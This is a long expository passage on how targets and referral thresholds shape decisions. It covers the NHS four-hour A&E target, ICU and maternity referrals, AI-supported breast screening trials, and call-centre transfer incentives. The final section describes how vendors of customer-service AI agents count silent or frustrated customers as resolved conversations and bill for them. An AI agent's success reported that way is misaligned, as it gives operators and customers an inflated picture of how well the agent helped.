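Reported waits fell quickly, with the share of patients spending more than four hours in the department dropping from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) doubted that all of the improvement was real. Officially, 96 percent of patients left within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, and nobody systematically audited the hospitals' records, so we can't tell whether the gap came from the patients' estimates or the records.

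Bevan and Hood also list ways hospitals gamed the target. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Under a separate rule, emergency patients needing admission had to have a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

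They count a peak in departures at four hours as gaming too. False records or needless admissions could cause one, but so could staff working faster once a patient had been there for three and a half hours. Gruber and colleagues found a very large peak in data from 2011 to 2013, and none in data from a major US hospital. To look for false records, they checked the last digits of the recorded waits, which should be evenly spread if nobody is adjusting them. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 percent of them. The share of patients admitted to a ward also jumped at four hours, so the target seemed to be changing medical decisions as well as how fast staff worked.

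### Separating the target from the patients

The target's effect was hard to measure because it applied to every hospital and nobody had systematic data on waits from before it began. Gruber and colleagues instead used the spike in departures just before four hours, drawing on records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after six hours and 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many would have left at each point in between without the target. Comparing the curve with the actual numbers shows how many patients left before four hours, rather than after, because of the target.

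That isn't enough to show that the target caused extra admissions. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the fourth hour would raise that hour's admission rate even if every doctor made the same decisions as before. Let ρ be the share of patients leaving in the fourth hour who would have left then anyway, a their admission rate without the target, and b the rate for those who would have stayed longer. The mix of patients alone would then produce an admission rate of

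ρa + (1 − ρ)b.

With invented figures of ρ = 0.7, a = 30 percent and b = 50 percent, this comes to 36 percent. If hospitals admitted 41 percent, the extra 5 percentage points are the effect of the target on doctors' decisions. The same calculation works for costs and deaths.

The calculation assumes that the patients whom staff hurried were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried only the healthier ones, the target would appear to save lives even if it didn't. The researchers tested this by running the calculation on characteristics that no hospital decision can change. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no effect, as expected if the assumption holds. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, which would tend to make the target look less beneficial than it was. Departments also had little choice about whom to hurry, because only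 three or four patients were approaching the limit in a typical hour.

### More admissions and fewer deaths

The table gives the estimated effects. The figure for time covers patients who left between three hours and six hours 40 minutes, and the other figures cover those who left in the fourth hour.

| Outcome | Effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Time in the department | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
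| Patients admitted to a ward | 4.6 percentage points higher (12%) |
| Tests in the department | 0.1 more per patient (4.6%) |
| Inpatient costs over 30 days | $126 higher per patient (5%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | 3.1% lower |

About three quarters of the extra admissions were patients who would otherwise have gone home. The researchers found no significant rise in procedures or days in hospital, so most of these admissions seem to have been placeholders. The government still paid for them. If the extra admissions account for the whole $126, each cost about $2,700.

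The fall in deaths is the strongest evidence for the target. Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target saved 17,800 patients in 2012/13. Using an earlier version of the study, the Institute for Fiscal Studies reported about 15,000 in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, and said one-year mortality among affected patients fell from 9 percent to 8.7 percent. The number of lives saved is therefore less certain than the fact that deaths fell. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14 percent in the published paper.

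Total costs, including emergency care, rose by about $129 per patient. Dividing this by the 0.003 fall in one-year mortality gives $43,000 for each person alive a year later because of the target. The researchers treat this as the cost of one year of life, which assumes that survivors live only one extra year and leaves out any later costs. The $43,000 is slightly above British health economists' usual benchmark of $28,000 to $42,000 and well below the usual American figure of $100,000.

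### A threshold the doctors would not have chosen

The deaths suggest that the doctors' own habits were not the right standard, so a change the target made to them was not necessarily a loss. Without the target, departments kept some patients waiting longer than was good for them. Gruber and colleagues offer two possible reasons but can't tell which is right. Doctors may not have fully shared their patients' interest in speed, or they may not have known how much it mattered.

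The target made doctors decide earlier and made them more willing to admit patients. The benefit seems to have come from the earlier decisions, so the lower threshold for admission wasn't necessarily an improvement. Waits and deaths both fell most for patients with the most serious diagnoses, although the target added no more admissions for these patients than for others. When wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions but reduced deaths by about as much. Fewer people died of strokes and pneumonia, where hours can matter, but deaths from cancer didn't change.

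A hospital might therefore keep most of the benefit without the needless admissions. For the man with chest pain, that could mean getting his blood test back in three hours.

The method can miss some of the target's effects because it assumes that patients who left very early or very late were unaffected. Gruber and colleagues tested part of this assumption and found that a build-up of patients near the limit delayed new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours, but didn't especially delay those likely to leave sooner. Their data start when a patient enters the department, however, so they would not include time spent in an ambulance outside. Bevan and Hood describe a hospital that shortened waits for new eye appointments, to meet a different target, by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, a harm that a study of the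 new patients alone would have missed.

Hospital care has also changed since 2013. According to the King's Fund in *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*, emergency departments can now investigate and treat some patients at length and then send them home instead of keeping them in overnight. A four-hour limit may therefore cause more needless admissions among these patients than it did in the years Gruber and colleagues studied.

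The four-hour limit is still in use, and how well hospitals are meeting it is disputed. In September 2026, NHS England celebrated the number of patients seen within four hours in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers*. A busy summer makes such a record easier to set. If visits rise from 2 million to 2.1 million while the share seen in time falls from 76 to 75 percent, the number seen in time still grows by 55,000. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, was less positive that month in *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. In *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, Lister (2026) called the improvement NHS England advertised in November very small.

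### When intensive care is full

Referral decisions can shift with workload even if nobody has set a target. Kim, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *ICU Admission Control*, studied 70,133 patients admitted through the emergency departments of 15 California hospitals. About one in ten went straight to an intensive care unit (ICU). An emergency doctor who thinks a patient needs intensive care calls an ICU specialist, and the two in effect negotiate over a bed.

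The researchers called an intensive care unit busy when it was fuller than it had been 95 percent of the time. In the raw data, about 10 percent of patients went to intensive care when the unit wasn't busy and about 4 percent when it was. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, the researchers estimated that a busy unit cut a patient's chance of admission by 53 percent. The drop appeared at every level of severity.

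To find out whether this hurt anyone, the researchers used the crowding as a natural experiment. Directly comparing intensive care patients with ward patients would have been misleading, because intensive care patients are sicker to begin with and stay longer. But whether the unit is full an hour before a patient leaves the emergency department should have nothing to do with how ill that patient is, so similar patients get different care by chance. The researchers also allowed for crowding on the wards where patients stayed later, which could itself affect recovery. They estimated that going to intensive care first shortened the hospital stay by about a third and reduced the chance of a later transfer up to intensive care by 77 percent. It also reduced readmissions within two weeks by 32 percent, though that estimate is less certain.

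They found no significant effect on deaths. Doctors told them that a patient at high risk of dying whom intensive care could clearly help would probably get a bed however full the unit was. The experiment can only measure effects on patients whose admission to intensive care depended on how full it was, not how many lives intensive care saves among the rest.

The threshold for intensive care seems to rise mainly when beds have nearly run out. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, which covers the same 70,133 patients, used a looser definition of crowding, with more than 90 percent of beds occupied. A third of patients arrived at a crowded time under that definition, and those eligible for intensive care were only 9 percent less likely to get it. Removing crowding as a barrier to admission would have saved an estimated 7.5 readmissions and 254 days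 of hospital care a year, a small saving across 15 hospitals.

Choosing which patients to admit may matter more than the number of beds. Kim and colleagues simulated a 21-bed unit and found that a better admission rule, based only on recorded data, would save about $1.9 million a year, roughly five times the benefit of adding a bed. The rule did worse than the doctors on some outcomes because it left out information they could observe but that wasn't in the records, such as a patient's mental state. Adding that information to the rule more than tripled the gain.

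Units also admitted more patients when recent discharges had left them with spare capacity. Kim and colleagues suggest that the specialist in charge may want to show that the nurses who have become free are still needed.

### When the midwives are busy

In a maternity unit, workload pushed referrals in the opposite direction. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) analysed 16,355 births over five years at a large British teaching hospital, where midwives handle deliveries and call in a doctor when they think one is needed. The doctor may then use instruments or perform an emergency caesarean. Staff were paid fixed salaries, so, unlike the GP practices with referral payments, they had no financial reason to refer more or less.

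The researchers compared very quiet periods (0.39 patients per midwife) with very busy ones (1.90). In the busy periods, midwives passed more of their complex cases to doctors and gave the simpler cases less care. Women with induced labour, whom the study treats as the complex cases, were 14.2 percent more likely to have a doctor-led delivery. Women whose labour had started by itself were 28.8 percent less likely to have an epidural, a form of pain relief that takes up a lot of staff time.

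The extra referrals raised the cost of a complex case by about £61, while fewer epidurals lowered the cost of a simple one by about £200. Patients didn't all do worse, and the mothers who went without epidurals left hospital sooner. Freeman and colleagues think the unit may have been overtreating some women when it was busy and others when it was quiet. But length of stay can't show whether it was right for a woman who wanted an epidural to go without one. That depends partly on how much her pain should count against other patients' need for the midwife, which is a value judgement that can't be settled from hospital records.

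### Letting the threshold follow the workload

These two studies found opposite effects because the pressure fell at different points in the referral. Doctors sent fewer patients to intensive care when it was full, whereas midwives, who were deciding whom to refer, referred more when they themselves were overloaded. A manager who sees only that referrals rose in a busy week can't tell whether there were more hard cases or staff had less time for each one. Software doesn't get tired, so its referral threshold will change with workload only if someone designs it to.

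Doctors can have good reasons to admit a patient when several beds are free but turn the same patient away when only one is left. Suppose admitting the patient to intensive care is worth 10 units of benefit, and a sicker patient, for whom a bed would be worth 40, may arrive before another bed comes free. If the unit has one bed left and the chance of this is 30 percent, using the bed now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than 10, so the doctor should keep the bed free. If several beds are free and the chance that the sicker patient finds none is 2 percent, the expected loss is only 0.8, so the doctor should admit the patient.

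This justifies raising the threshold only as much as the scarcity requires, and it depends on knowing which cases are worth 40. The intensive care doctors apparently protected the patients most likely to die. A trigger for referring questions of value would need a similar exception when the stakes are high.

A threshold that moves with workload does make missed referrals easier to study. Reviewers can compare similar cases from busy and quiet periods, as Kim and colleagues did, and see what happened to those turned away because it was busy. Questions of value have no outcome like a readmission rate to compare, but reviewers could use quiet days to check cases that fell below the threshold on busy ones.

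## Breast-screening AI that decides which scans get a second reader

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Nearly all the women are healthy, so the second reader usually finds nothing to add. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,270 second readings. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so health services would like to save the second reading for scans where it is likely to help.

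Software can give each scan a risk score and refer only the high-scoring scans to a second radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every scan. If a scan looks doubtful, the reader can take it to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

### Three ways to choose the cut-off

The simplest cut-off sends a set share of scans to a second reader. The Swedish trial known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used Transpara, a commercial system that scores scans from 1 to 10 and is calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of them. Scans that scored 10 went to two readers and the rest to one. Earlier studies gave some support for choosing a tenth, having found 87 to 90 percent of the cancers detected at screening among scans that scored 10.

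A second method ties the software's recall rate to that of human readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system meant to replace the second reader in England, with a panel settling disagreements. They aimed for a threshold at which the software's recall rate would be at most two percentage points higher than the first human reader's.

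The third method weighs benefits against harms. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) used the Youden index, choosing the threshold that maximised the share of cancers flagged plus the share of healthy scans left unflagged. This gives a missed cancer an unstated weight relative to a needless flag. The data held 130 cancers and 22,543 healthy scans, so flagging one more cancer adds 1/130 to the total and flagging one more healthy scan subtracts 1/22,543. The index therefore treats a missed cancer as about 173 times as bad as a needless flag, a ratio that depends only on how common cancer is.

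### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Sixteen radiologists read the scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. For the AI group, they could see each scan's score, and the software also marked suspicious spots on scans scoring 8 or more. It put a special flag on the riskiest 1 percent of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

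The table takes its workload and recall figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the trial's latest results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

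| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings than with double reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main test was whether AI-supported reading would produce at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The method passed, but the fall could easily be chance. The result is therefore too uncertain to support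 the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The 20 percent margin was a value judgement, which Lång and colleagues say they made with the workload in mind. A 20 percent increase over the control group's rate of interval cancers would mean one extra for about every 2,800 women, and AI-supported reading saves about 2,600 readings for that many women. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the margin would have allowed one extra interval cancer for every 52 hours of work saved. The trial couldn't show whether that exchange would have been fair, and its results haven't required anyone to decide.

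### What interval cancers reveal about missed referrals

U.S. Bank had to sample alerts below its threshold to find its missed referrals. In breast screening, some missed referrals become apparent without sampling, because a cancer that a second reader would have caught may grow into a lump the woman can feel. This makes screening an unusually fair test of a referral trigger designed to save work.

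But an interval cancer isn't proof of a mistake. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan, and some of the others will have grown since. Comparison with the control group accounts for this, because cancers that nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups. A large difference between the groups would therefore point to the way radiologists read the scans.

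Slow-growing cancers are harder to account for, because the next screening may find them before the woman notices anything. In the older English data that Kelly and colleagues used, women were screened every three years. 336 cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers), and 789 were found at the next screening. Their software would have flagged about a quarter of each group. Counting only interval cancers therefore leaves out many cancers that may have been visible earlier.

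MASAI also changed several things together. Most scans lost their second reader, but the remaining reader saw a risk score and, on the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. The marks may have helped find more cancers than the missing second readers would have, in which case marks plus two readers might have done better still. The trial shows that the combined changes are safe compared with double reading, but it can't isolate how many cancers were missed because of the cut-off.

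### Would a cut-off of 8 have been better?

Lång and colleagues published a breakdown by score for the first 80,000 women, half of them in the AI group. The last column of the table is a rough estimate. It assumes that adding a second reader finds 10 percent more cancers at every score, about the average gain from ordinary double reading.

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found | Second readings per extra cancer |
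|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,100 | 51,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 150 |

A programme that gives every scan two readers already accepts about 2,270 second readings per extra cancer found. By that standard, scans scoring 8 or 9 should also get a second reader, while those scoring 7 or less clearly should not. Including the 8s and 9s would have cut the workload by about 37 percent instead of 44 percent and found perhaps three more cancers. The gain may be smaller, because the software's marks could already have shown the first reader what a second would have caught. Still, a cut-off chosen for its expected benefit might well have sent more than the top tenth of scans to a second reader.

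### ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used a fixed score to decide which scans went to the consensus meeting. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the scans of 55,581 women, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a scan above the fixed score went to the meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could work out which cancers any pair of readers would have found. Hernström and colleagues reported that one radiologist plus AI found 4 to 5 percent more cancers than two radiologists. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported fewer false positives overall.

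This design compares the methods on the same women, so chance differences between groups can't distort the result. It also shows directly which cancers the second radiologist caught and the other two readers missed. But because every woman had all three readings, later interval cancers can't show what would have happened with only two. The study also can't show how carefully a radiologist reads when no other person will check the scan.

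The German PRAIM study was much larger, with 463,094 women, but it let radiologists choose whether to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported that screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and led to slightly fewer recalls. The study shows that the system can work in ordinary clinics nationwide. Its comparison is weaker than MASAI's because the radiologists who chose AI, or the scans they used it for, may have differed from the rest.

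### When the top tenth changes

A score of 10 marks the top tenth of the scans the maker used for calibration. A new clinic's scans may differ, so the share that scores 10 there may not be a tenth. In MASAI, the software gave 7.2 percent of scans a score of 10. The same version gave that score to 10.1 percent of scans in a Norwegian study, where the women were aged 50 to 69 and the machines came from a different manufacturer.

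Suppose a programme screens equal numbers of women under 50 and older women, and 5 percent of the younger group and 15 percent of the older group score 10. If the programme sends every scan that scores 10 to a second reader, it sends 10 percent of scans. If the older group grows to 80 percent of the women, it sends 13 percent under the same rule. Managers who hold the share at 10 percent, like those with the 3 percent target, would withdraw the second reader from some women whose own risk hasn't changed. Eisemann and colleagues note that recent guidelines recommend extending screening to both younger and older women, so the mix of ages is likely to change.

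Differences between machines can be more harmful, because the overall share of scans flagged may look normal. Blum and colleagues ran one commercial system on scans from three types of machine in a Swiss programme. A single threshold flagged 18.6 percent of scans overall, but 23.5 percent of those from Siemens machines and only 5.0 percent of those from Philips machines. A woman's chance of being flagged therefore depended partly on which clinic she went to. The system missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips scans. The maker had trained it mostly on images from other manufacturers.

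Setting a separate threshold for each machine cut the flagged share to 12.7 percent and the missed cancers to 14, but eight of those were still on Philips scans. Moving a threshold can correct for scores that are all too low on one machine, but it can't help much if the software is worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue on that machine's scans. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to be used without the AI.

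A software update can change which women get a second reader while barely changing the share who do. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, including the one from MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans. The share scoring 10 rose from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The newer version gave a 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. Among 200 interval cancers, the total scoring 10 went from 90 to 89, but 23 women gained a score of 10 and 24 lost it. Under MASAI's rule, those 24 would have lost their second reader, and a manager watching only the totals would have missed the change.

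### Resetting the threshold after two weeks

Kelly and colleagues set the AI system's thresholds using scans from about 2016 and tested the system at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. Newer scanning machines were probably part of the reason. In the older data, scans from one newer machine had a recall rate of 10.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective.

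The team raised the thresholds after about two weeks, using the recall rate as a proxy because nobody yet knew which women would turn out to have cancer. The AI's recall rate fell to 6.7 percent at the first service and 10 percent at the second, which was still more than five points above the human reader. The change was sensible because the original rates would have overwhelmed the clinics. But a threshold tied to the recall rate can hide a real rise in cancer, and cancer was more common among the women screened after the change. The trial included only 73 cancers, too few to measure a modest loss of detection.

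Clinics can measure a recall rate within weeks, but counting interval cancers takes years. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results were published in January 2026. By then, the newer version of Transpara had been available to clinics for more than a year. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update isn't realistic. Lång and colleagues instead planned to store MASAI's scans and run new versions on them, which would immediately show which women with known cancers would lose their second reader. Clinics would still have to monitor each new version, because stored scans can't show how it will handle new machines.

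### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so treating them only does harm. A method that finds 29 percent more cancers may be finding more of these. Hernström and colleagues reply that the AI group in MASAI had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the early kind least likely to spread, than the control group (three in each). Most of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit.

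That reply is incomplete. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have become apparent within two years. They may be dangerous cancers caught early or harmless ones that did not need to be found, which is overdiagnosis. If both groups have their next screening in the same way, early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group, while overdiagnosis would not. The 80.5 percent in the results table makes the AI group look slightly better than it should, because finding a harmless cancer counts as a success.

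### Readers who trust the score

Radiologists might also rely too much on the AI's scores. MASAI's designers showed them the scores hoping that they would look harder at risky scans and raise fewer false alarms on safe ones. The readers recalled only 39 percent of the women with the special flag, so they did not simply follow the software. The more worrying mistake is to pass a scan too quickly because its score is low. That would show up as more interval cancers, and these didn't rise. But Lång and colleagues warn that reliance could grow as radiologists come to trust the software. Their readers were also mostly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone.

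If first readers rely on the software's scores, the problem with machines would get worse. When the software scores one machine's scans too low, a scan that shows cancer gets no second reader, and the first reader sees a reassuringly low score.

Lång has described follow-up work that runs the AI on the control group's scans to see how scores influence readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The same data could answer the question the trial left open. Two radiologists read every control scan without an AI score, so researchers could run a below-threshold test by taking the tens of thousands of scans the software would have scored 9 or lower and counting the cancers that only the second reader noticed.

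MASAI's results also come from one reading centre, one make of machine and one AI system, in a programme that recalls only about 2 percent of women. Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening anyway, according to Lund University. England is moving more slowly, with a £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November. A full count of the women's interval cancers will take longer than the trial, because English women are normally screened every three years.

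## Call centres and customer-service AI

Call centre failures can be harder to trace than cancers missed by screening, which usually turn up in medical records later. A customer whose problem isn't solved may just give up, and the company may count the call as a success.

Many call centres have two tiers. A first-line adviser answers the call and tries to solve the problem, and can transfer the caller to an expert, who knows more and often earns more. The adviser is the gatekeeper, and a transfer is a referral. Managers usually judge the first tier by some mix of four figures:

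- handling time, the average time an adviser spends on a call
- first-contact resolution, the share of problems that advisers solve without the customer having to get in touch again
- transfer rate, the share of calls an adviser transfers
- containment rate, which matters most where software answers first

### Which calls should an adviser pass on?

Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and then either tries to solve it or refers it to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it, so the firm wants the gatekeeper to try problems up to a certain level of complexity and refer the rest.

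A simplified version with invented costs shows where the cut-off comes from. Let x run from 0 for the easiest call to 1 for the hardest, with calls spread evenly in between, and suppose an adviser fails on a call with probability x. An attempt costs $4 and an expert costs $10. If the attempt fails, the customer calls back and gets an expert, which costs the firm the $10 plus $2 in lost goodwill. The adviser should try the call when

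4 + 12x < 10,

or x < 0.5, and refer the harder half straight away.

In Shumsky and Pinker's model, the gatekeeper (here, the adviser) knows how complex each problem is and how good she is at solving it. The firm knows neither, so it can't check whether she was right to refer a particular call. But it can count referrals, so it might, for example, pay a bonus to advisers who refer exactly half their calls.

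| Which calls the adviser refers | Referral rate | Average cost per call |
|---|---|---|
| The harder half | 50% | $8.50 |
| Half at random | 50% | $10.00 |
| The easier half | 50% | $11.50 |

All three advisers earn the bonus. Few advisers would refer exactly the wrong calls, but one who doesn't listen long enough to judge the problem will get results close to the middle row, which costs as much as sending every call to an expert.

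Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay agents for the number of customers they serve. Paying for volume alone would tend to make agents transfer more calls, because transferring a call is often the quickest way to finish it.

A single target also works badly when advisers differ in skill. If a better adviser fails only half as often, with probability x/2, the condition becomes 4 + 6x < 10, which holds for every call except the very hardest. She should refer almost no calls, but a 50 percent target would make her pass on calls she could solve. Shumsky and Pinker find that the firm may be able to solve this by offering two contracts, so that each kind of adviser picks the one that suits her, or by designing one contract under which both kinds decide well.

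### Paying for the part of the job that shows

An adviser's job includes getting through calls, which is easy to measure, and judging which callers need someone else, which is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what a bonus does to a job like this. Suppose the worker's effort cost C depends only on the total attention she gives, however she divides it. If she gives t₁ to the first task and t₂ to the second, and earns α₁ and α₂ for each unit, she is left with

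α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Whenever α₁ is larger than α₂, moving a minute from the second task to the first raises her pay without requiring more effort, so she spends no time on the second task. A task that nobody can measure has an α of zero, so any bonus on the other task will draw her attention away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract, even when one task is easy to measure. This makes sense only if the worker would do both tasks reasonably well without a bonus.

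They also suggest splitting the work so that one person gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest. A two-tier call centre looks a little like this, with front-line advisers taking routine calls and a second tier taking difficult ones. But the front-line adviser also decides which calls are difficult, so the judgement that is hardest to measure stays with the person under the most pressure to meet targets.

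Workers respond less starkly than the formula predicts. *Making the right call* (2025) studied call-centre bonuses that rewarded call quality rather than the number of calls. High-skilled workers responded to the bonus without slowing down. Low-skilled workers spent significantly longer on each call, which fits the theory, but their measured performance did not respond to the bonus.

### Twenty points off for a transfer

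The best field evidence comes from *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021), which studies the call centre of an unnamed mid-sized US bank. In late 2017, managers noticed that some advisers transferred 3.8 percent of calls from customers who couldn't get into online banking, while others transferred 36.9 percent, so some were probably transferring too many or too few. In April 2018 the bank introduced a new monthly scorecard that affected advisers' bonuses and shifts.

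ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard*, an article by one of the researchers, gives the scoring rule. Every call started at 80 points. The adviser gained up to 20 points for finishing in less than 85 percent of the average time for that type of call and lost 20 for transferring it.

| | Finished quickly | Finished slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser solves the problem | up to 100 | 80 |
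| Adviser transfers the call | up to 80 | 60 |

Managers wanted advisers to transfer long problems early and keep short ones. The rule partly encourages this, because a very quick transfer can score as much as a slow solution. But once a call has passed the 85 percent mark, solving it earns 80 points however long it takes, and transferring it earns 60. Advisers often discover that they can't solve a problem by trying and failing, which takes time. The rule therefore discourages transfers most when the adviser has learned the most about whether the caller needs an expert.

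The median transfer rate for these calls fell from 13.6 percent in the six months before the change to 8.9 percent in the six months after. Over twelve months it fell from 13.9 to 9.8 percent. The managers had acted because they thought rates varied too much. Rates fell for most advisers, but not for the roughly 15 percent who transferred the most.

These figures compare one call centre before and after, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The lower transfer rate also doesn't show which calls advisers kept. They may have kept calls they could solve, which saved customers from repeating their story to a second person, or calls they couldn't solve, which meant customers spent longer with someone who couldn't help.

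### Too few transfers and too many

Hathaway and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 273 people recruited online played the adviser. The first attempt at a problem took 10 units of time and had a 50% chance of solving it. If it failed, the player could make a second attempt, which always worked but took longer, or transfer the problem and start a new one. Players earned 100 points for each problem they solved before time ran out.

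Without a penalty, players transferred more problems when the second attempt took longer. They transferred 36 percent of the problems they could have when it took 15 units, and 68 percent when it took 30. This was roughly what the pay rewarded, since it did not depend on what happened to the customer after the transfer.

Other players lost 10 points for each transfer. A fair comparison needs two situations in which transferring is equally attractive. With no penalty and a second attempt that takes 25 units of time, always transferring earns 50/10 = 5 points per unit of time, and never transferring earns 100/22.5 = 4.44. With the penalty and a second attempt that takes 30 units, the figures are 45/10 = 4.5 and 100/25 = 4. Always transferring earns 12.5 percent more than never transferring in both cases, yet players transferred 65 percent of the time without the penalty and 55 percent with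 it.

Across all versions of the game, Hathaway and colleagues estimate that a penalty made players 14.4 percentage points less likely to transfer when transferring and staying paid the same. A manager who sets the penalty at exactly what a transfer costs the firm may therefore get fewer transfers than intended. The effect shrank to two percentage points when transferring paid about 25 percent more than staying, so the overreaction seems to matter most when the two options pay similar amounts. The players earned about $4 each, and an adviser with a monthly bonus at stake might react differently.

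A target for handling time encourages advisers to transfer calls, as paying for volume does. Suppose an adviser has nine calls of 6 minutes and one that would take 20. Her average is 7.4 minutes if she keeps the long call, and 5.6 if she transfers it after 2 minutes. The transfer may be right if the problem is difficult. But a confused caller with a simple problem can also take 20 minutes, and an expert would be no quicker.

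ICMI calls this "passing the buck" and asks managers to check whether their scorecards allow it. Call Centre Helper's *7 Simple Tips for Designing Call Centre Agent Incentive Programmes* warns that judging advisers by time per call encourages them to rush, while judging them by first-contact resolution discourages them from asking for help. These trade warnings are weaker evidence than the bank's figures, but they agree with the experiment.

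### Customers who leave without a word

When an AI agent, a program that answers customers by itself, handles first-tier support, someone has to decide what counts as a solved problem. Many customers read the answer and leave, and the conversation log looks the same whether they got what they needed or gave up.

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an assumed resolution, and says it charges for one even if the customer was frustrated with the answer and just left. Intercom deducts the resolution if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help.

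The definition also covers some conversations in which the customer asked for a person. A company can set Fin to ask questions to collect information before handing a conversation over. If a customer asks for a person, gets these questions and stops replying, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, has a similar category called "resolved implied". According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a session can fall into this category if it times out when the agent isn't waiting for the user to reply. If the agent is still waiting, the session counts as abandoned. Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* describes a resolved session as one in which the user gets a closing survey and either answers yes or leaves without answering. The escalation count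 can include conversations that never reach a live person, because Microsoft records an escalation when the transfer step runs.

Zendesk tries to separate silent customers who got what they asked for from those who didn't. If nobody follows up within 72 hours, Zendesk says, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent met the request. Zendesk calls a conversation that passes a "verified resolution" and one that fails a "contained resolution", and it charges its clients only for verified resolutions.

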